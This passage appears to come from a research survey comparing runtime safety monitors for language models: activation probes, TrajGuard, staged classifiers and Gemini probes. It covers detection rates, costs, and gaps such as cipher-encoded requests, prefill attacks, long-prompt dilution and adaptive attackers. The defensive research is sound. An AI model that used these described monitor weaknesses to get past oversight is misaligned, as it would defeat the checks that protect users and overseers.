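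Refusal training has most of its effect on the first few tokens of an answer, so one remedy is to return the model to that point again and again. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, do this without changing the model's weights:

1. The model writes its answer as usual. At regular intervals, such as every 25 or 100 tokens, the system pauses it.
2. The system makes a temporary branch of the text so far. It reuses the keys and values that the attention heads have already computed, so the model doesn't have to read everything again.
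3. In the branch, it inserts the fixed tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's answer.
4. In the "rethinking" version, the model continues the branch for up to 20 tokens. If it writes a refusal, the system returns that and stops the answer.
5. In the probe version, the model writes nothing in the branch. A linear probe reads the activations at the inserted tokens, and the system stops the answer if the probe detects harm.
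6. Otherwise the system discards the branch, and the answer continues as if nothing had happened.

The researchers trained the probe on 30,000 conversations, sampling the activations every 25 tokens. In most models, it separated harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy when it read the inserted tokens, but it was clearly less accurate when it read the last token of the answer. The activations at the inserted tokens seem to combine evidence of harm from the preceding text, perhaps because refusal training has often linked these tokens with the decision to refuse.

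The main test used prefills taken from harmful answers. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 prefilled tokens, as a range across four sets of harmful requests. The last column gives refusals or false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Method | Stopped or refused after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless requests stopped or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
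| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian, an IBM guard | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |

Recovery training, the method of Qi and colleagues, used examples with at most 100 harmful tokens, which probably explains why it does worse after 500. The probe's detection rate stayed near 100% at 2,500 tokens. The probe also held up better under later training. Fifty steps of ordinary instruction training cut the recovery-trained model's refusals after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%, while the probe's detection rate was still above 99% after 1,000 steps.

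The over-refusal figures for the probe, the rethinking version and the guards include only alarms raised by the check. Users would also get the model's own refusals, so adding the probe doesn't reduce over-refusal from 14.0% to 0.4%. On seven ordinary tests of maths, programming and knowledge, the probe stopped at most 1.8% of answers. None of these tests used harmless prefills that matched the harmful ones in style and length. All the harmful prefills came from one fine-tuned model, whose style might have made them easier to spot.

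Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and uses 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the answer is. A guard model reading 10,000 tokens takes nearly 500 milliseconds and uses 938 megabytes. A probe check requires about as much computation as writing one more token, so running it every 25 tokens adds roughly 4%. The rethinking version can write 20 tokens at each check, so it can add up to 20% even if it runs only every 100 tokens. Unlike the probe, rethinking can work without access to the model's activations.

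The main tests covered prefills, attacks in the prompt and later training, but not encoded requests. If a model decodes a request and answers in plain words, those words come before the inserted tokens in the branch, which would avoid the delay that Frank's experiments suggested. An encoded answer would be harder to judge.

Zhang and colleagues leave tool use to future work and suggest inserting the tokens just before an agent acts. But the branch would still contain the tool descriptions, and Pan and colleagues found that these weaken the refusal signal. The rethinking version might therefore be weakened too, and so might the probe, unless its training included agents.

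### Watching the activations at every token

Monitoring the answer as it grows has had a direct test on encoded requests. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, describe a monitor that compares each new token's activations with those for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. At layer $l$ and token $t$, the risk is

$$r_{l,t} = d^{\,\text{harmless}}_{l,t} - d^{\,\text{harmful}}_{l,t}$$

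where each $d$ is the distance from the centre of one group, adjusted for how widely that group spreads. The risk is positive when the activation lies closer to the harmful group. The monitor averages it over eight layers and a window of eight tokens, then smooths it further. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and the model itself judges whether the text so far is safe.

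The table gives the rate of harmful answers to requests written in ciphers.

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 on the prompt | Qwen3Guard on the prompt | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16% | 16% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 13% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 41% | 41% | 25% | 19% |
| Vicuna-7B | 39% | 39% | 25% | 13% |
| Average | 29% | 29% | 19% | 14% |

Llama Guard's check on the prompt made no difference. TrajGuard halved the average, mostly because of drops in Mistral and Vicuna. With about 100 requests per model, the 6-point drops in the two Llama models could be due to chance. Ciphers were also among the hardest of the study's 12 attacks for TrajGuard, which reduced harmful answers to about 5% across all of them.

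The judge caused some of the remaining failures. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a guard model fine-tuned on similar disguises, the average failure rate for ciphers fell from 14% to about 7%. The monitor was the same, so in about half of the original failures it had probably flagged the answer and the first judge had allowed it to continue.

TrajGuard adds 5.2 milliseconds per token in Vicuna, compared with 38.5 for Llama Guard 3. It raises false alarms on harmless but sensitive questions by 1.5 points. On those questions and ordinary instructions together, false alarms rise by 1.0 point with the judge and 18.4 points without it. The study didn't include harmless questions written in cipher. If unusual text alone pushes activations toward the harmful group, the monitor would use the judge more often, and over-refusal would depend on how well the judge decodes ciphers.

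The two methods differ in where they look for signs of harm. Any-Depth Alignment found that the last token of an answer becomes a worse guide to harm as the answer gets longer, whereas TrajGuard found that the answer's tokens drift toward the harmful group. TrajGuard averages over several tokens and layers, which may recover a signal too noisy to use at one token.

Any monitor of this kind can only use what the model has decoded. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same probe to Llama 3.1 before and after the model was fine-tuned to read several ciphers. After fine-tuning, the probe separated harmful from harmless text much better, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe therefore has little information to use when a model can't read a cipher, though such a model is also unlikely to give useful help.

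*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) runs a safety check at a random 20% of the steps while a model writes. It reports much better detection than with a single check on the finished answer.

### Anthropic's staged classifiers

Companies that serve millions of users need checks with very few false alarms and little extra computation. Anthropic's first system, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. It raised refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that these separate classifiers could miss a harmful request scattered across a long prompt, or an answer in harmless-sounding words whose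 meaning was clear only from the prompt.

They closed the gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model writes. This takes about 50% more computation than the system it replaced, so they divided the work into stages. In the final version, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every token. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange as well. The system combines the two scores:

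$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The first stage can raise many false alarms because an alarm only triggers a check by the second classifier. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to that check.

Training a probe to react at the right moment is difficult when each example has only one label for the whole conversation. A conversation that turns harmful at the end may begin like a harmless one, and ordinary training would punish the probe for treating that beginning as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position $t$ a weight

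$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens. Positions with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the beginning as harmless and react when the harm appears. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a large penalty.

Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

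| System | Computation (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the newer designs. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 at the old rate. This is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

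No tester got past the final system on all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme found an attack that worked on all eight against the two-stage system without a probe, though it took substantial effort and automated tools. All these results concern weapons, a narrow subject for which Anthropic wrote detailed rules, so they are weak evidence of how well the design would catch other kinds of harm.

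Besides using little compute, the probe complements an outside classifier. Its errors overlapped less with an outside classifier's errors than two outside classifiers' errors did with each other, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. The combination could help with encoded text, because the probe has access to whatever Claude has decoded, while the classifier has to decode the text itself. The published results don't test this separately.

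### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's system, the probes in this study read only the prompt, so they can't catch harm that first appears in the answer.

Their hardest problem was length. A simple probe averages its score over all $n$ tokens:

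$$f_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, and $w$ is the set of weights the probe has learned. If 50 tokens score 10 and another 900,000 score 0, the average is about 0.0006. This is dilution in its plainest form, and it happens in the check rather than in the model. The probe that the researchers chose takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps only the highest:

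$$f_{\text{window}} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its learned importance. In the example, the highest window would still score 10. The table gives the share of attacks that each method missed, with false alarms on long harmless prompts in the last column.

| Method | Very long prompts | Conversations that turn harmful | Known attacks | Requests disguised by another model | False alarms, long prompts |
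|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Highest window | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The researchers trained all three probes only on short prompts. Training an attention-weighted probe on long prompts too made it competitive, but took 22 times the resources. The window mostly solved the problem of length, but still missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns and more than two-fifths of the requests that another model had disguised as a story. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

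Their staged design differs from Anthropic's in passing on only the cases where the probe's score is neither very low nor very high. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges those cases, and the probe decides the rest alone. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer weighted errors, though the margins of error are wide. The weighting treats a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) proposes a similar rule for encoded training data, where the highest scores lead to rejection and middle scores lead to review.

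### Many checks in one long task

Frequent checks give a system more chances to catch harm, but also more chances to stop harmless work. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens with a check every 25 goes through 400 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task would have a 33% chance of being interrupted. The true figure could be much lower because errors are not independent, and a probe that misjudges one sentence will probably misjudge the next. Smoothing the scores and using a second judge also reduce false alarms. But the tests of Any-Depth Alignment and TrajGuard on harmless prompts used short questions and instructions, so they don't show how often either method would interrupt a long task.

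An agent's check also has to distinguish harmful material from harmful behaviour. An assistant that reads an abusive email and declines to forward it has harmful text in its context but has done nothing wrong. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe trained to identify where in an interaction the harm occurs. The probe's score should rise at a harmful request, fall if the model refuses and rise again if the model later starts to help. A program could then hold back tool calls while the score is high. Such a check would suit the tasks of Ding and colleagues, whose agents almost never refused after the first step, but none of the experiments described here tests it on those tasks.

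### The designs compared

In the table, "encoded requests" means tests that measured how a design handles them.

| Design | What it sees | When it runs | Running cost | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, then answer (Bin Safi) | The model's own rewriting of the request | Once, before the answer | One extra response per request | Poor decoding removes the harmful meaning; over-refusal untested |
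| Guard on the original prompt (Zhang and colleagues, *Unread or Unenforced?*) | The encoded text | Once, before the answer | One pass through a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Blocks at most 2% of harmful prompts in true ciphers |
| Guard with decoding (Yang and colleagues, *DecipherGuard*) | The request after decoding | Once, before the answer | Decoding plus a guard model; total not measured | Unfamiliar encodings; may block harmless encoded text |
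| Any-Depth Alignment, probe (Zhang and colleagues) | Activations that reflect the request and the answer so far | Every 25 tokens or so | About 25 ms and 2–3 MB per check | Encoded requests and tool use untested |
| TrajGuard (Liu and colleagues) | Activations during the answer, then the text if there is an alarm | Every token | 5.2 ms per token | About 14% harmful answers to encoded requests |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham and colleagues) | Activations, then prompt and answer together | Every token; second stage for 5.5% of traffic | 3.5% of the previous system's computation | Covers only weapons; encoded requests not reported separately |
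| Gemini probes (Kramár and colleagues) | Activations for the prompt, then its text if the probe is unsure | Before the answer | About 1/50 of using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every prompt | Harm that first appears in the answer; attackers who adapt |
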